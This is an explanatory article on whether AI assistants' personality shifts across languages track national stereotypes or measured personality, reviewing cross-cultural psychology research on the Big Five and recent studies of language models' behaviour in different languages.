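# Does an AI assistant's personality follow national stereotypes when the language changes?

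## What the question asks and how it could be answered

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini work in dozens of languages, but they do not come across the same way in all of them. The same request may get a warmer reply in one language and a blunter or more cautious one in another. Researchers have begun to ask whether these differences follow national stereotypes, match how speakers of each language actually talk to one another, or have a more mundane cause.

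Baluta (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Response Consistency in Large Language Models*, gave Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 twelve prompts in six European languages. In one deliberately vague prompt, the user said that some unnamed people had told them "it would be better if we didn't come" and asked what to do. All three German replies asked for more information and gave no guidance. The English replies also pointed out that the message was unclear, but they were warmer and offered to help once the user had explained.

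Baluta attributes the German replies to German habits of conversation, which on this account prize exact information over guesswork. That may be right, but the replies also fit the stereotype, common in jokes, of Germans who will not proceed without full details. It is too easy to find a suitable habit after seeing the results. German replies used lists less often than English ones (63.9% against 72.2%), which does not fit the German reputation for order, and Baluta attributes this to German convention too, in this case that of academic prose. When asked to explain neural networks, Claude used dart throwing in German, wine tasting in Romanian and apartment prices in French, and here Baluta does ask whose stereotypes the model is reproducing. The evidence is thin in any case, because one assessor judged the replies, there were only three runs per prompt, and the paper describes the Spanish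 replies to the vague message in two conflicting ways.

### Stereotypes, averages and norms

Most psychologists describe personality with five broad traits, known as the Big Five. Neuroticism is a tendency toward worry, anger and low mood. Extraversion covers sociability, energy and cheerfulness. Openness covers curiosity and a taste for new things. Agreeableness covers trust, kindness and modesty, and conscientiousness covers order, diligence and self-control. Each trait divides into narrower facets, six per trait in the standard long questionnaire. The facets of extraversion, for example, are warmth, gregariousness, assertiveness, activity, excitement seeking and positive emotions.

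People fill in such a questionnaire about themselves, or someone who knows them well fills it in about them. The mean score of a nation's members is the *measured national average*. People tend to rate themselves against their compatriots, so a talkative person in a talkative nation may score as average. This *reference-group effect* can hide real differences between nations.

A *national stereotype*, which psychologists also call national character, is the personality that people believe is typical of a nation's members. To measure these beliefs, Terracciano, Abdel-Khalek and colleagues (2005), in *National Character Does Not Reflect Mean Personality Trait Levels in 49 Cultures*, wrote the National Character Survey, a questionnaire of 30 items, one for each facet of the Big Five. They asked respondents, most of them students, to describe the typical member of their own culture, for example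 as more likely to be anxious, nervous and worrying or at ease, calm and relaxed. The answers give a profile of this imagined person on the same traits as the measured average of real people.

*Conversational norms* are shared expectations about how to speak in a given situation, such as how plainly to refuse an invitation or whether to praise a colleague's draft before criticising it. According to *PragAlign* (2026), a study of AI help with replies in Chinese and Japanese, politeness depends on distance, power, imposition (how much one person is asking of the other), rights and obligations. These factors describe the relationship and the occasion rather than the speaker's personality, so a shy employee and an outgoing one may send the director the same formal e-mail.

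Allik, Realo and McCrae (2023), in *Conceptual and methodological issues in the study of the personality-and-culture relationship*, make a similar distinction in psychology between habits and traits. In the theory they describe, culture shapes people's habits, which are only signs of their underlying traits. For example, roller coasters are rare in the Philippines, so few people there endorsed an item about enjoying them. It would be a mistake to conclude that Filipinos dislike thrills. Allik and colleagues acknowledge that a stronger claim in the theory, that culture doesn't affect the traits themselves, is highly controversial. The distinction between habits and traits doesn't depend on that claim.

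### How a model comes to have a manner

A large language model, the kind of program behind these assistants, acquires its manner in two stages. In the first, pretraining, a computer runs the model over a huge amount of text and adjusts the model's internal numbers so that it gets better at predicting the next fragment of a word. Tone helps with prediction because an angry forum thread usually continues angrily and a letter of condolence usually continues gently. A model that predicts both well has to be able to produce both, so after pretraining it can write in many manners but has no settled one.

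Developers then train the model on the behaviour they want, using example conversations and ratings of its replies. Anthropic uses the term "character training" for the part of this work that concerns manner and values. The resulting assistant is fairly stable, though perhaps less so in some languages than in others. Baluta suggests that one source of variation may be ratings that come mostly from English speakers. Developers also don't always decide what behaviour they want in each language. Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages*, published in July 2026, acknowledges that the company's written guidance for Claude asks for warmth, caution and honesty without specifying how these should vary between languages.

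"Personality" here means a pattern in a model's outputs. A model scores high on agreeableness if its answers would count as agreeable coming from a person. The score doesn't show whether there are feelings or a character behind the text. *Demeanour* is a more modest word for how an assistant comes across in its replies.

A *language effect* is the change in a model's behaviour when only the language of the exchange changes. It differs from the effect of a *nationality label*, a statement in the prompt that the user, or the character the model plays, comes from a given country. *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation* (Won and Hu, 2026) suggests that one cannot stand in for the other, although it tested a native-speaker persona, which is similar to a nationality label but not the same. Eight models chose a course of action for each of 600 questions about everyday personal problems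 from an English advice forum. They chose confrontation, or taking the matter up directly, 34.1% of the time in English and 28.8% of the time when working in one of twelve other languages. When they worked in English but played a native speaker of one of those languages, the figure was 32.3%, much closer to the plain English figure.

### What could produce a language effect

Anthropic found that Claude is warmer in Hindi than in Russian. There are five main explanations for a difference like this, and more than one can be true.

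The explanation most favorable to the developers is that the assistant has picked up local conversational norms. Perhaps Hindi speakers expect more encouragement from an adviser than Russian speakers do, and the assistant provides it. To support this explanation, researchers need evidence from Hindi and Russian speakers about what they expect, because otherwise any difference between the replies could be attributed to a local norm.

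Alternatively, the replies may follow the speakers' measured traits. If agreeable people write agreeable text, a model trained on text from a more agreeable population might be more agreeable too. This requires national averages to differ enough to affect what people write, but *Personality traits across countries* (2017) found support for similarities between countries rather than differences.

A model may draw on stereotypes about Russians when the conversation is in Russian, since its training text contains jokes about foreigners, travel writing and film villains. It could also match a stereotype without having learned any beliefs about the group. *National character stereotypes mirror language use* (Snefjella, Schmidtke and Kuperman, 2018) distinguishes a nation's persona, the character that its members' words convey, from its personality. The paper's toy example is a group that writes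 a lot about hiking, tents and bird watching. Readers will come to think of that group as adventurous, whether or not its members score high on adventurousness or spend much time outdoors. A model trained on the group's writing could seem adventurous for the same reason.

A fourth possibility is that the differences come from how the model was trained rather than from the speakers of each language. Anthropic suggests that training for consistent values may work better in languages with abundant data, and that some languages' data may include a larger share of text with a particular tone, such as professional writing. If so, the differences should depend on the model as well as the language, and there is some evidence that they do. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) compared prompts in English with prompts in the user's native language, naming the same country in both.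 Switching to the native language moved Claude further towards collectivist values, which put family and group before the individual, but moved Gemini the other way. Since the languages were the same for both models, the speakers' norms or traits alone cannot explain the direction of the effect.

Finally, the difference may be an artefact of translation or measurement. In *Cross-Lingual Persona Effects in LLM Negotiation*, Eom and Khandwekar (2026) had two copies of Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash, one as buyer and one as seller, haggle over the same twelve classified advertisements in English and in Korean. The copies reached a deal in 52.5% of the English runs and 77.3% of the Korean ones. This gap could reflect Korean courtesy, since the Korean dialogue softened its refusals and counter-offers more, but it could also come from the instructions, which were in Korean too. Eom and Khandwekar warn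 that an order to be "headstrong" may be stronger or weaker in translation.

Their figures are evidence against the simplest version of that worry. The gap was widest for buyers who had no instruction about temperament. Of these, 25.0% reached a deal in English and 73.6% in Korean. But those buyers still worked from a translated description of their role and target price. In the English condition with the fewest deals, 32 negotiations broke down, and in 28 of them the buyer walked away after treating its target as a hard limit. If the Korean wording made the target sound more like a hope than a limit, that might explain part of the gap.

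Translation quality also varies between languages, so a translation error can look like a cultural difference. Won and Hu checked their machine-translated questions by translating them back into English and scoring how closely the meaning matched the original. The average score ranged from .876 for Japanese to .976 for Spanish. When they kept only the questions that scored at least .95, 139 of the 600 remained in Japanese and 463 in Spanish. With the full set of questions, the models chose confrontation less often in most languages when they worked in the language itself than when they played a native speaker of it in English. Using only the higher-scoring questions did not reverse this difference in any of the twelve languages. Bad translation therefore does not account for the difference, but each new experiment needs its own check.

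Allik and colleagues note that cultures differ in how readily people agree with questionnaire statements, regardless of content, and in how often they choose the ends of a scale. These habits can be mistaken for differences in personality.

### A test that can tell stereotypes from traits

National stereotypes seem to be inaccurate. Terracciano and colleagues report a median correlation of .04 between stereotyped and measured traits. A model's personality profile can therefore resemble a country's stereotype without resembling the average personality measured there, or the reverse. If stereotypes were accurate, it would be hard to tell which of the two a model was following. The test is to give the model a personality questionnaire in a given language and compare its scores with both the stereotype of a country where people speak that language and that country's measured average.

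The comparison needs a measure of *profile agreement*. An ordinary correlation registers only whether two profiles rise and fall together. The intraclass correlation (ICC) also drops if one profile lies higher than the other overall, or swings more widely. Let x and y be the two profiles' scores on a trait, and let m be the mean of all the scores in both profiles. Then, summing over the traits,

ICC = 2Σ(x − m)(y − m) / [Σ(x − m)² + Σ(y − m)²]

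Identical profiles score 1, unrelated ones about 0, and mirror images −1. Here is an invented country, with each score given as a deviation from the worldwide average:

| Trait | Stereotype | Measured average | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuroticism | −4 | 2 | −3 |
| Extraversion | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Openness | 0 | −2 | 1 |
| Agreeableness | −6 | 1 | −4 |
| Conscientiousness | 4 | −2 | 2 |

Every column adds up to zero, so m is zero and drops out. For the model and the stereotype, the products of the paired scores are 12, 24, 0, 24 and 8, which add up to 68, or 136 when doubled. The squares add up to 104 for the stereotype and 46 for the model, 150 together, and 136/150 is .91. For the model and the measured average, the products add up to −12, or −24 when doubled. The squares add up to 14 for the measured average and 46 for the model, 60 together, and −24/60 is −.40. The model's scores therefore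 resemble the stereotype of the country but not the measured average of the people who live there.

The level of the scores matters as well as the pattern. If the model had matched the stereotype's ups and downs exactly but scored five points higher on every trait, an ordinary correlation would still be 1, but the intraclass correlation (ICC) would be .54.

An ICC of .91 with the stereotype does not show how the model acquired that profile, since jokes about a nation and the nation's own writing could produce the same number. Conversational norms have no Big Five profile, so the comparison cannot test them directly. With only five traits, two profiles can also agree quite well by chance. Comparing thirty facets is safer, and Terracciano and colleagues treat an ICC above .57 across that many as significant at the .001 level. The test has little power in a country such as Poland, where the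 stereotype partly agrees with the measured average.

### A language is not a country

Stereotypes and measured averages describe nations or cultures, but an assistant that receives a message in Spanish has only the language as a cue. Terracciano and colleagues surveyed five Spanish-speaking samples. On a scale where 50 is the worldwide mean, Chileans' ratings of the typical Chilean averaged 43.2 for extraversion, and Puerto Ricans' ratings of the typical Puerto Rican averaged 60.6. Argentina, Peru and Spain fell in between. The average of the five is about 53, which is close to the scores for Argentina and Peru but far from those for Chile and Puerto Rico. The survey did not include Mexico, which has more Spanish speakers than any other country.

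The survey's data for Arabic are incomplete. It included Kuwait, Lebanon and Morocco, but only the Kuwaitis answered in Arabic; the other two samples answered in English. The stereotypes also differ between countries. Kuwaitis rated their typical compatriot at 56.5 for agreeableness, and the Lebanese rated theirs at 44.6. A model's profile in Arabic could match one of these and not the other, so if a researcher used only one country for the comparison, the choice of country would partly determine the result.

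English is the hardest case because 14 of the survey's 49 samples answered in it, including those from India, Nigeria, Botswana and Malta. Canadians and Americans have similar measured profiles, with an ICC of .66, but their stereotypes of themselves are nearly opposite, at −.53. An assistant writing in English could therefore come close to both countries' measured averages, but it could not match both stereotypes. Researchers can name the country in the prompt, but then they must work out whether the nationality label or the language made the difference.

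## Surveys of people: national stereotypes against measured personality

To tell whether a model follows a national stereotype or the actual personality of that nation's people, researchers need data on both. The main source is a 2005 study by Terracciano and colleagues, which compared a survey of people's beliefs about their own nation with personality test scores. It found almost no relationship between the two. Critics have since argued that the tests are at fault rather than the stereotypes. If they are right, the national averages from those tests are a poor standard for judging a language model.

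### Agreement about the typical person

Terracciano and colleagues collected 4,170 questionnaires in 49 cultures on six continents. They discarded 181, nearly all because the respondent had given the same kind of answer many times in a row, which left 3,989. Most of the cultures were nations, but England and Northern Ireland counted separately, as did French-speaking and German-speaking Switzerland. Respondents first rated the typical member of their own culture on the 30 five-point scales of the National Character Survey. Then the researchers asked them, without warning, to rate the typical American.

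Any two respondents from the same culture agreed only weakly. The median reliability of a single rater across the 30 facets was .17, and agreement between two people who describe someone they both know well is about twice as high. But individual quirks cancel out when many people rate the same thing. If one rater has reliability r, the average of k raters has reliability

kr / [1 + (k − 1)r]

The survey averaged 81 raters per culture. With r at .17 and k at 81, the formula gives 13.77/14.6, or .94, which is the median that Terracciano and colleagues report for the facets. Another 81 students from the same country would therefore give the typical compatriot nearly the same average ratings.

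Students at four American sites also gave similar descriptions of the typical American, with intraclass correlations (ICCs) between .76 and .89, and men's and women's descriptions of their compatriots hardly differed. The stereotypes were also stable over time. *The Inaccuracy of National Character Stereotypes* (McCrae, Chan and colleagues, 2013) describes repeat surveys in Estonia, Poland, Slovakia, Germany and the Czech Republic, in which new raters gave profiles that matched those from five years earlier at .78 or better. Lebanese and Italian views of Americans changed little during the months when the United States invaded Iraq.

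### Comparing the typical person with real people

The measured averages came from the Revised NEO Personality Inventory, a standard 240-item questionnaire that covers the same 30 facets. Terracciano and colleagues used 11,479 descriptions of real people by someone who knew them, from 47 of the cultures, and 25,732 self-reports from 30 of them.

They first compared profiles within each culture. If stereotypes were accurate, the survey's description of a typical Pole would resemble the average personality of actual Poles. To some extent it did, with an ICC of .40 for the observers' ratings and .46 for the self-reports. Poland was the only country where both were significantly positive. Across all 47 cultures, the median ICC with the observers' ratings was .00. The lowest was −.57, in England, where students' descriptions of a typical compatriot tended to be the opposite of observers' ratings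 of actual English people.

Agreement with the observers' ratings was significantly positive in Lebanon, Australia and New Zealand, as well as Poland, and significantly negative in England, Flemish-speaking Belgium, Denmark and Russia. With self-reports, it was significantly positive in Poland and Japan and significantly negative in Russia and Burkina Faso. The results would look much like this if stereotypes had no connection with real personality, with agreement positive in a few countries, negative in about as many, and near zero in most. Of these figures, only England's passes the paper's stricter threshold, which allows for the number of facets in each profile.

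The median of .04 comes from a second comparison, which takes one trait at a time and checks, for example, whether cultures that think of themselves as extraverted have more extraverted members. It is the median of 70 correlations, which compare stereotypes on five broad traits and 30 facets with both observers' ratings and self-reports. Eleven of the facet correlations, five of them negative, were significant before correction for the number of tests, but none was significant afterward. The only effect that appeared with both kinds of measurement was negative. In cultures whose members scored higher on openness to feelings, people described their typical compatriot as less emotionally sensitive.

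Some individual scores show how far a national stereotype can be from measured personality. On both scales, 50 is the international average and 10 points is one standard deviation, a common measure of spread.

| Culture and trait | Stereotype | Observers' ratings of real people |
|---|---|---|
| German-speaking Switzerland, conscientiousness | 62.7 | 53.5 |
| Chile, conscientiousness | 38.4 | 52.2 |
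| Indonesia, conscientiousness | 34.3 | 49.6 |
| Australia, extraversion | 58.1 | 53.8 |
| Estonia, extraversion | 38.1 | 52.1 |
| Canada, agreeableness | 58.6 | 49.9 |
| United States, agreeableness | 42.5 | 49.1 |
| Czech Republic, agreeableness | 45.2 | 54.2 |

Australians think of themselves as extraverted, and observers agree. Estonians think of themselves as the least extraverted people in the survey, but observers rated them almost as extraverted as the Australians. Czechs consider the typical Czech rather disagreeable, but observers rated Czechs well above average in agreeableness.

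### How much nations differ

The stereotypes of Swiss and Indonesian people are 28 points apart on conscientiousness. In observers' ratings, the same two populations are 4 points apart, and the largest gap between any two cultures on this trait is 8 points.

This comparison is a little unfair because the points are different units. Ten points represent the spread among ratings of typical people for stereotypes, but the spread among actual individuals for measured personality. McCrae and colleagues therefore put more weight on a 2009 survey by Realo and colleagues, in which Finns, Estonians, Latvians, Lithuanians, Poles and Belarusians used the same 30 National Character Survey items to rate themselves and the typical member of their nation. Differences between the six nations were six times as large in the stereotypes as in the self-ratings.

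McCrae and colleagues argue that in many cases there may be no real difference for a stereotype to exaggerate. Their example is Canada and the United States, which have similar measured profiles but nearly opposite stereotypes. Canadians see the typical Canadian as calm and agreeable, while Americans see the typical American as rather disagreeable, yet observers' ratings of agreeableness in the two countries differ by less than a point. Neither stereotype fits its own population well. The ICC between the stereotype and the measured profile was −.03 for Canadians and .23 for Americans.

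The size of these differences gives a rough check on a language model. If its personality scores in two languages differ by two standard deviations, the speakers' traits are an unlikely explanation, because populations differ far less than that, while stereotypes of them can differ that much. A small difference would be harder to interpret, since either traits or stereotypes could explain it.

### The replication in 26 countries

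The original survey asked about "the typical" member of a culture, and nobody knows whom respondents pictured. One Ugandan may have pictured a young man and another an old woman. If national stereotypes differ by age and sex, the average of these answers might not describe anyone.

McCrae and colleagues removed this ambiguity. They asked 3,323 people in 26 countries, most of them in their early twenties, to describe a typical adolescent, adult or old person of a stated sex in their own country. The average descriptions resembled the 2005 stereotypes reasonably well (the median correlation between a country's old and new profiles was .50), but they were hardly more accurate. Across all 30 facets and 26 countries, the new stereotypes correlated at .12 with observers' ratings of real people. The correlation ranged by group from .00 for adolescent boys to .14 for adult women.

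The same questionnaires also cover beliefs about age and sex. In earlier analyses, these beliefs correlated at .74 with measured differences between young and old people, and at .67 with measured differences between men and women. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two sets of scores have in common, which is 55% for age, 45% for gender, and a little over 1% for nationality.

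The high figures for age and gender show that 30 short items can capture an accurate stereotype when people have one, but they don't show that the measured national averages are sound. Researchers can compare men with women, or the old with the young, within a single country, where everyone answers the same translation and has roughly the same idea of what counts as tidy or talkative. Comparisons between nations, however, depend on the translations being equivalent and on people in every country sharing that idea.

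McCrae and colleagues did find some signs of accuracy. For five facets (anger, vulnerability to stress, tender-mindedness, order and deliberation), stereotypes correlated significantly with at least two of the three sets of measured scores. They caution that these correlations may be due to chance. Order and deliberation both belong to conscientiousness, the trait at the centre of the later dispute.

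### Outsiders do no better

Realo and colleagues tested whether foreigners describe a nation more accurately than its own people, who may be too proud or too modest to describe it fairly. They asked raters in Estonia, Finland, Belarus, Lithuania, Latvia and Poland about the typical Russian. The raters largely agreed with one another (median ICC .58), but their views did not match the measured profile of Russians (ICCs from −.39 to .31). Austrians, Czechs, Germans, Poles and Slovaks also mostly agreed in their views of each other, and those views did not match measured personality either. In Russia, a survey led by Allik (2011) came to a similar conclusion about beliefs in a distinctive "Russian soul".

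Knowing both countries well doesn't seem to make people's national stereotypes more accurate. Terracciano and colleagues cite a study by Church and Katigbak, who asked Americans and Filipinos who had lived in both countries which nation was higher on each of the 30 personality facets. The judges broadly agreed with one another, but their judgments didn't match the differences between Americans' and Filipinos' self-reports.

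A nation's view of itself can also differ from how foreigners see it, and a model could learn either view. Anthropic found Claude warmer in Hindi than in Russian, which seems to match how foreign films portray Russians. But in the 2005 survey, Russians rated their typical compatriot at 56.5 for agreeableness, one of the highest scores, and Indians rated theirs at 59.3. A model that followed these self-images would be agreeable in both languages, to a similar degree. Explaining the gap by stereotype would require evidence about how foreigners describe Russians, or about a narrower trait than agreeableness.

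### What seems to shape the stereotypes

If national stereotypes don't come from observing people's personalities, they must come from something else that many people know about a country, possibly its weather. Across the 49 cultures, a country's annual temperature correlated at .54 with how warm its people are thought to be. McCrae and colleagues attribute this to metaphor, which leads people to infer a warm character from a warm climate without noticing.

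Italy provides a good test of that idea because the climate varies within one nation. The south is only a few degrees warmer than the north, yet southern Italians are stereotyped as more than one and a half standard deviations higher in interpersonal warmth than northerners. The temperature difference could hardly explain that gap alone, and McCrae and colleagues suggest that contrast between the two regions amplifies the effect. The stereotypes make little sense as descriptions, because northern Italians are half the population of Italy but the stereotype of them is almost the reverse of the stereotype of Italians (−.72).

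Wealth may also shape national stereotypes. People tend to assume that rich people are competent and hard-working, and they may assume the same of rich countries. Raters around the world agree that Americans are competent, but those from poorer countries think so more strongly. Across 48 countries, ratings of Americans' competence correlated at −.51 with the wealth of the raters' own nation. This may be because the United States does not seem especially rich to people from wealthy countries such as Switzerland. *Personality traits, national character stereotypes, and climate–economic conditions* (2013) also names temperature and economic conditions as influences on national stereotypes.

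This finding also weakens one of the checks in the 2005 survey. People in some cultures might rate others more harshly than people elsewhere do, so Terracciano and colleagues subtracted each person's rating of the typical American from that person's rating of a compatriot to cancel out any general harshness. The adjusted stereotypes were no more accurate, with a median ICC of .03 against the observers' ratings. But the method assumes that people in all cultures see Americans the same way, and their views differ at least on competence.

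The evidence that people stereotype themselves in contrast to their neighbours is weaker. Canada and the United States fit this idea well, and so do mainland China and Hong Kong, whose stereotypes of themselves do not resemble each other (−.25). Contrast might also explain why Canadians' stereotype of themselves is closer to the Indian one than to the American one. But the Czech and Slovak stereotypes are moderately alike (.43), and so are the Serbian and Croatian ones, although these peoples had recently separated and might be expected to stress their differences. Contrast probably matters for some pairs of countries and not for others.

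### The case against the measured averages

All of this assumes that personality tests can be compared across nations. Heine, Buchtel and Norenzayan (2008), in *What do cross-national comparisons of personality traits tell us?*, argued that they can't. They checked both the stereotypes and the tests against signs of conscientiousness that don't depend on people's opinions of themselves, including the speed of postal workers, the accuracy of bank clocks, national wealth and life expectancy. Nations that did well on these measures had a reputation for conscientiousness but did not score higher on it in self-reports or peer ratings.

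Self-reported conscientiousness is sometimes the opposite of what people would expect. Poor countries with short life expectancy tend to score higher than rich ones. Japan has a reputation for diligence, but Japanese self-reports averaged 42.6 on a scale where the American norm is 50. Marginal Revolution's *Conscientiousness vs. working hard* (2019) quotes the economists Heckman, Jagelka and Kautz, who found that South Korea ranked second to last in conscientiousness and first in hours worked.

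Heine and colleagues argued that the Japanese may rate themselves low on diligence because they compare themselves with other diligent Japanese, which is called the reference-group effect. Peer ratings don't solve the problem because the peer makes the same comparison.

*Comparability of Self-Reported Conscientiousness Across 21 Countries* (Mõttus, Allik and colleagues, 2012) describes an earlier experiment by Heine and others that seemed to show the effect directly. Japanese people who knew Canada, and Canadians who knew Japan, completed a questionnaire about how independent they were. The expected difference between the two cultures appeared when each group compared itself with the other, but not when people compared themselves with their compatriots or received ordinary instructions. But people who compare themselves with foreigners have to imagine the foreigners, and they may imagine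 a stereotype. A Canadian who believes that Japanese people always defer to the group will feel very independent by comparison, whether or not the belief is true.

### How far the reference-group effect can go

If everyone compared themselves only with their compatriots, every nation would have the same average. Let t be how far a nation's true level on some trait lies from the world average, and suppose that people judge themselves against a standard that moves with it by a fraction c. Then the nation's average score, also as a distance from the world average, is

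score = t − ct + e = (1 − c)t + e

where e is measurement error. When c is 1, only error remains. When c is one half, the differences between nations shrink by half but the nations stay in the same order, apart from error. The effect can hide a difference completely, but to turn it round c would have to be greater than 1: people's standards would have to vary between nations even more than their behaviour does. That could happen where a culture prizes a trait far beyond its actual level. It is a stronger claim than that people compare themselves with their compatriots.

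National averages are fairly consistent. McCrae and colleagues compared three independent data sets, made up of self-reports from 36 cultures, observers' ratings of adults from 51, and observers' ratings of adolescents from 24. For each facet, they checked whether the nations that scored high in one data set also scored high in another. The median correlation was .52, so the averages are not just error. But they could partly reflect how people use rating scales. If Koreans, for example, avoid the ends of the scale when describing both themselves and their friends, their averages will be similar across data sets for that reason too.

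Comparing Canada with the United States gives a better argument. Heine and colleagues suggested that neighbouring countries have similar scores because they share standards. But if two populations share a standard, even a strange one, and get similar scores, they must really be similar, so opposite stereotypes of them cannot both be right. McCrae and colleagues admit that their arguments are not conclusive, since differences in two countries' standards could cancel out differences in their traits.

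### Are clocks and wealth signs of conscientiousness?

The other reply is that Heine and colleagues chose the wrong indicators. Raters know which countries are rich. If they infer diligence from wealth, even false stereotypes of conscientiousness will correlate with wealth, so the correlation can't count as evidence that the stereotypes are true. McCrae and colleagues point to the 50 American states, where people presumably share one national standard. Average conscientiousness in those states correlated at −.19 with wealth, so richer states did not score higher.

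The measures based on postal clerks and clocks are open to the same objection. Levine and Norenzayan measured the pace of life in large cities in 31 countries by timing how fast pedestrians walked and how fast postal clerks completed a simple request, and by checking the accuracy of public clocks. The pace was fastest in Japan and Western Europe and slowest in poor countries, so these indicators partly measure wealth. Faster places also had higher rates of smoking and of death from coronary heart disease. Among individuals, conscientious people smoke less and live longer, so these rates would seem to contradict the idea that a fast pace of life shows that a population is conscientious.

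Mõttus, Allik and Realo (2010), in *An attempt to validate national mean scores of Conscientiousness*, question more generally whether findings about individuals apply to nations. The very few people who look after a country's bank clocks may not resemble the rest of the population. A relationship among individuals can also reverse among nations. For example, unhappy people are more likely to kill themselves, yet happier nations have higher suicide rates. Similarly, South Koreans may work long hours because their employers or families demand it.

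Mõttus and colleagues then ran a broader test with 18 national indicators, including smoking, road deaths, corruption, democracy and ease of starting a business. They predicted in advance how each facet of conscientiousness should correlate with these indicators. In observers' ratings, competence, dutifulness and self-discipline roughly fit the predictions, with correlations between the predicted and actual patterns of .43 to .53. In self-reports, order and achievement striving went against the predictions (−.61 and −.50). The researchers acknowledge that their predictions were partly guesswork, but a general reference-group effect should have distorted all the facets in much the same way, and the results instead differed between facets.

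Their figures for national differences also depend on who does the rating. In self-reports, Germans averaged 46.7 for conscientiousness and Indians 54.9, a gap of about 8 points. In observers' ratings, both averaged 52.3. The two kinds of score use different norms, so the Germans' two averages can't be compared directly, but the gaps between the two nations can.

Another puzzling correlation is that nations whose people rate themselves as more conscientious appear to be more corrupt. According to *The personality of corruption* (2008), wealth accounts for the link.

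### A direct test with anchoring vignettes

Mõttus and colleagues designed the 21-country study to test whether people in different countries apply different standards. The 2,965 students rated their own conscientiousness on six facets and then rated the same 30 imaginary people, described in short passages called anchoring vignettes. One character, Alex, rarely works less than 12 hours a day, took his last holiday five years ago and hopes to become manager. Because Alex is the same everywhere apart from his name, which translators could change, national differences in his ratings must come from the raters.

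The vignettes can also correct the self-ratings. Suppose two students in different countries both rate themselves 4 out of 5 for orderliness. The first rates a character in a vignette 3, and the second rates the same character 5. The first student rated himself above the character and the second rated herself below, so he is more orderly on the corrected scale. This works only if each person judges themselves and the characters by the same standard.

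Students in different countries ranked the characters in much the same order, with a median correlation of .93 between countries. National background accounted for a median of 4% of the variation in ratings of a character, compared with 9% for self-ratings. Standards therefore varied less between countries than self-ratings did, but they would have to vary more to produce the kind of reversal discussed above. In countries where students rated the characters generously, they didn't consistently rate themselves generously.

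Correction changed the ranking of countries only moderately. The corrected and uncorrected rankings correlated at .78 to .93, depending on the facet, and a typical country moved about two places, but Estonia rose ten places on dutifulness and Hong Kong fell ten on self-discipline. Higher conscientiousness was still linked to lower national wealth.

The vignettes are the study's weak point. Many had to be vague to make sense in both Benin and Japan, and a vague description leaves little room for strict and lenient raters to differ. If a character is simply "well organized", everyone will call him organized. Mõttus and colleagues note that ratings of one of the most specific vignettes did correlate with self-ratings across countries, at .47, as a reference-group effect would produce. The study also covered only students and a single trait. When McCrae and colleagues reviewed the evidence a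 year later, nobody had tested standards for the other four traits.

### How people use the rating scale

A second paper on the same data, *The Effect of Response Style on Self-Reported Conscientiousness Across 20 Countries* (Mõttus, Allik and colleagues, 2012), used the vignettes to examine a different problem, extreme responding, which is the habit of choosing the ends of a rating scale. For each student, it divided the number of 1s and 5s by the number of 1s, 2s, 4s and 5s, leaving out the neutral 3s. Students who used the extremes for some characters tended to use them for others, whether the character was conscientious or careless. Extreme responding was rarest in Hong Kong, South Korea, Germany and Japan, and common in several African and Southeast Asian samples, in Poland, and in the Chinese city of Changchun.

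The effect of such a habit on the average would cancel out if equal numbers of people leaned towards each end of the scale, but most people describe themselves as fairly conscientious. In a population where 70% lean towards "organized" and 30% towards "disorganized", the average is 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 2 = 3.4 if everyone answers moderately, with a 4 or a 2. If everyone answers with a 5 or a 1, it is 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 1 = 3.8. The population looks more conscientious in the second case, although the same share of people lean each way.

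Across the 22 samples, extreme responding correlated at .70 with self-reported conscientiousness. When Mõttus and colleagues corrected statistically for extreme and neutral answers, Hong Kong rose 11 places in conscientiousness, Germany 8, South Korea 7 and Japan 3, while Malaysia and Changchun each fell 7. The correlation between conscientiousness and national wealth shrank from −.71 to −.33 and was no longer significant. Much of the puzzle that Heine and colleagues described may therefore come from how people fill in questionnaires. But extreme responding is more common in poorer countries, so correcting for it may also remove some real difference between rich and poor populations.

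McCrae and colleagues read this result differently, citing the .68 correlation between the corrected and uncorrected rankings as a sign that the order of countries stays similar. It is partly preserved, but a correlation of .68 means the two rankings share only 46% of their variance. For individuals, the correction made almost no difference (.98). Answering habits can matter much more in comparisons between countries, whose averages lie only a few points apart.

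Besides extreme responding, Replication Index's *Cross-Cultural Comparisons of Personality* (2020) describes another habit, in which Asian respondents are less inclined to inflate their scores on desirable traits. Japan's low average for conscientiousness could reflect both habits. The reputation of the Japanese for diligence may therefore be more accurate than the self-reports suggest, although this does not confirm the stereotype.

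### Which comparisons can be trusted

Later work has somewhat softened the 2005 conclusion. *How Accurate Are National Stereotypes?* (Hřebíčková, Mõttus and colleagues, 2018) compared methods of measuring accuracy, with 16,713 participants in Central Europe and 1,090 around the Baltic Sea. Stereotypes were most accurate when people rated themselves and the typical compatriot with the same method, and when the researchers compared only the order of the traits. Realo and colleagues, who had also used one questionnaire for both ratings, found significant agreement in four of their nine samples: Poles, Finns, Russians and adult Estonians.

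Using one questionnaire for both sets of ratings removes differences between instruments that might hide real agreement, but it could also create agreement, because a respondent's habits of answering affect both sets. Comparing the order of traits can also produce agreement that isn't specific to the nation. People nearly everywhere describe themselves as more friendly than depressed, and if they describe their typical compatriot the same way, the two profiles will agree. McCrae and colleagues guarded against this by expressing each trait relative to its average across countries, and their accuracy figures were low.

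Poland is the exception in nearly every study because its stereotype resembles its people's measured personality, but chance could still explain this. If 49 nations have unfounded stereotypes, one or two of those stereotypes will match by luck. Because both the stereotype and the measured profile are stable, the match will reappear whenever someone repeats the survey.

The measured averages are least certain for conscientiousness. Germans, for example, have a reputation for conscientiousness (59.5 in their own ratings of the typical German), and observers rate them slightly above the international average. Their self-reports are low but rise in the ranking after correction for response style. If a language model scored high on conscientiousness in German, the score could therefore reflect either the stereotype or a real trait that self-reports understate.

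Agreeableness in Czech and extraversion in Estonian would be better tests. Each language is spoken mainly in one country, and the stereotype and the observers' ratings fall on opposite sides of the average, 9 points apart for Czechs and 14 for Estonians. A model that became more reserved in Estonian would be closer to Estonians' stereotype of themselves than to the observers' ratings. These tests would still be valid only if the translated questionnaire measures the same thing as the original, which researchers can check by giving both versions to bilingual people.

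## Bilingual people tested in both their languages

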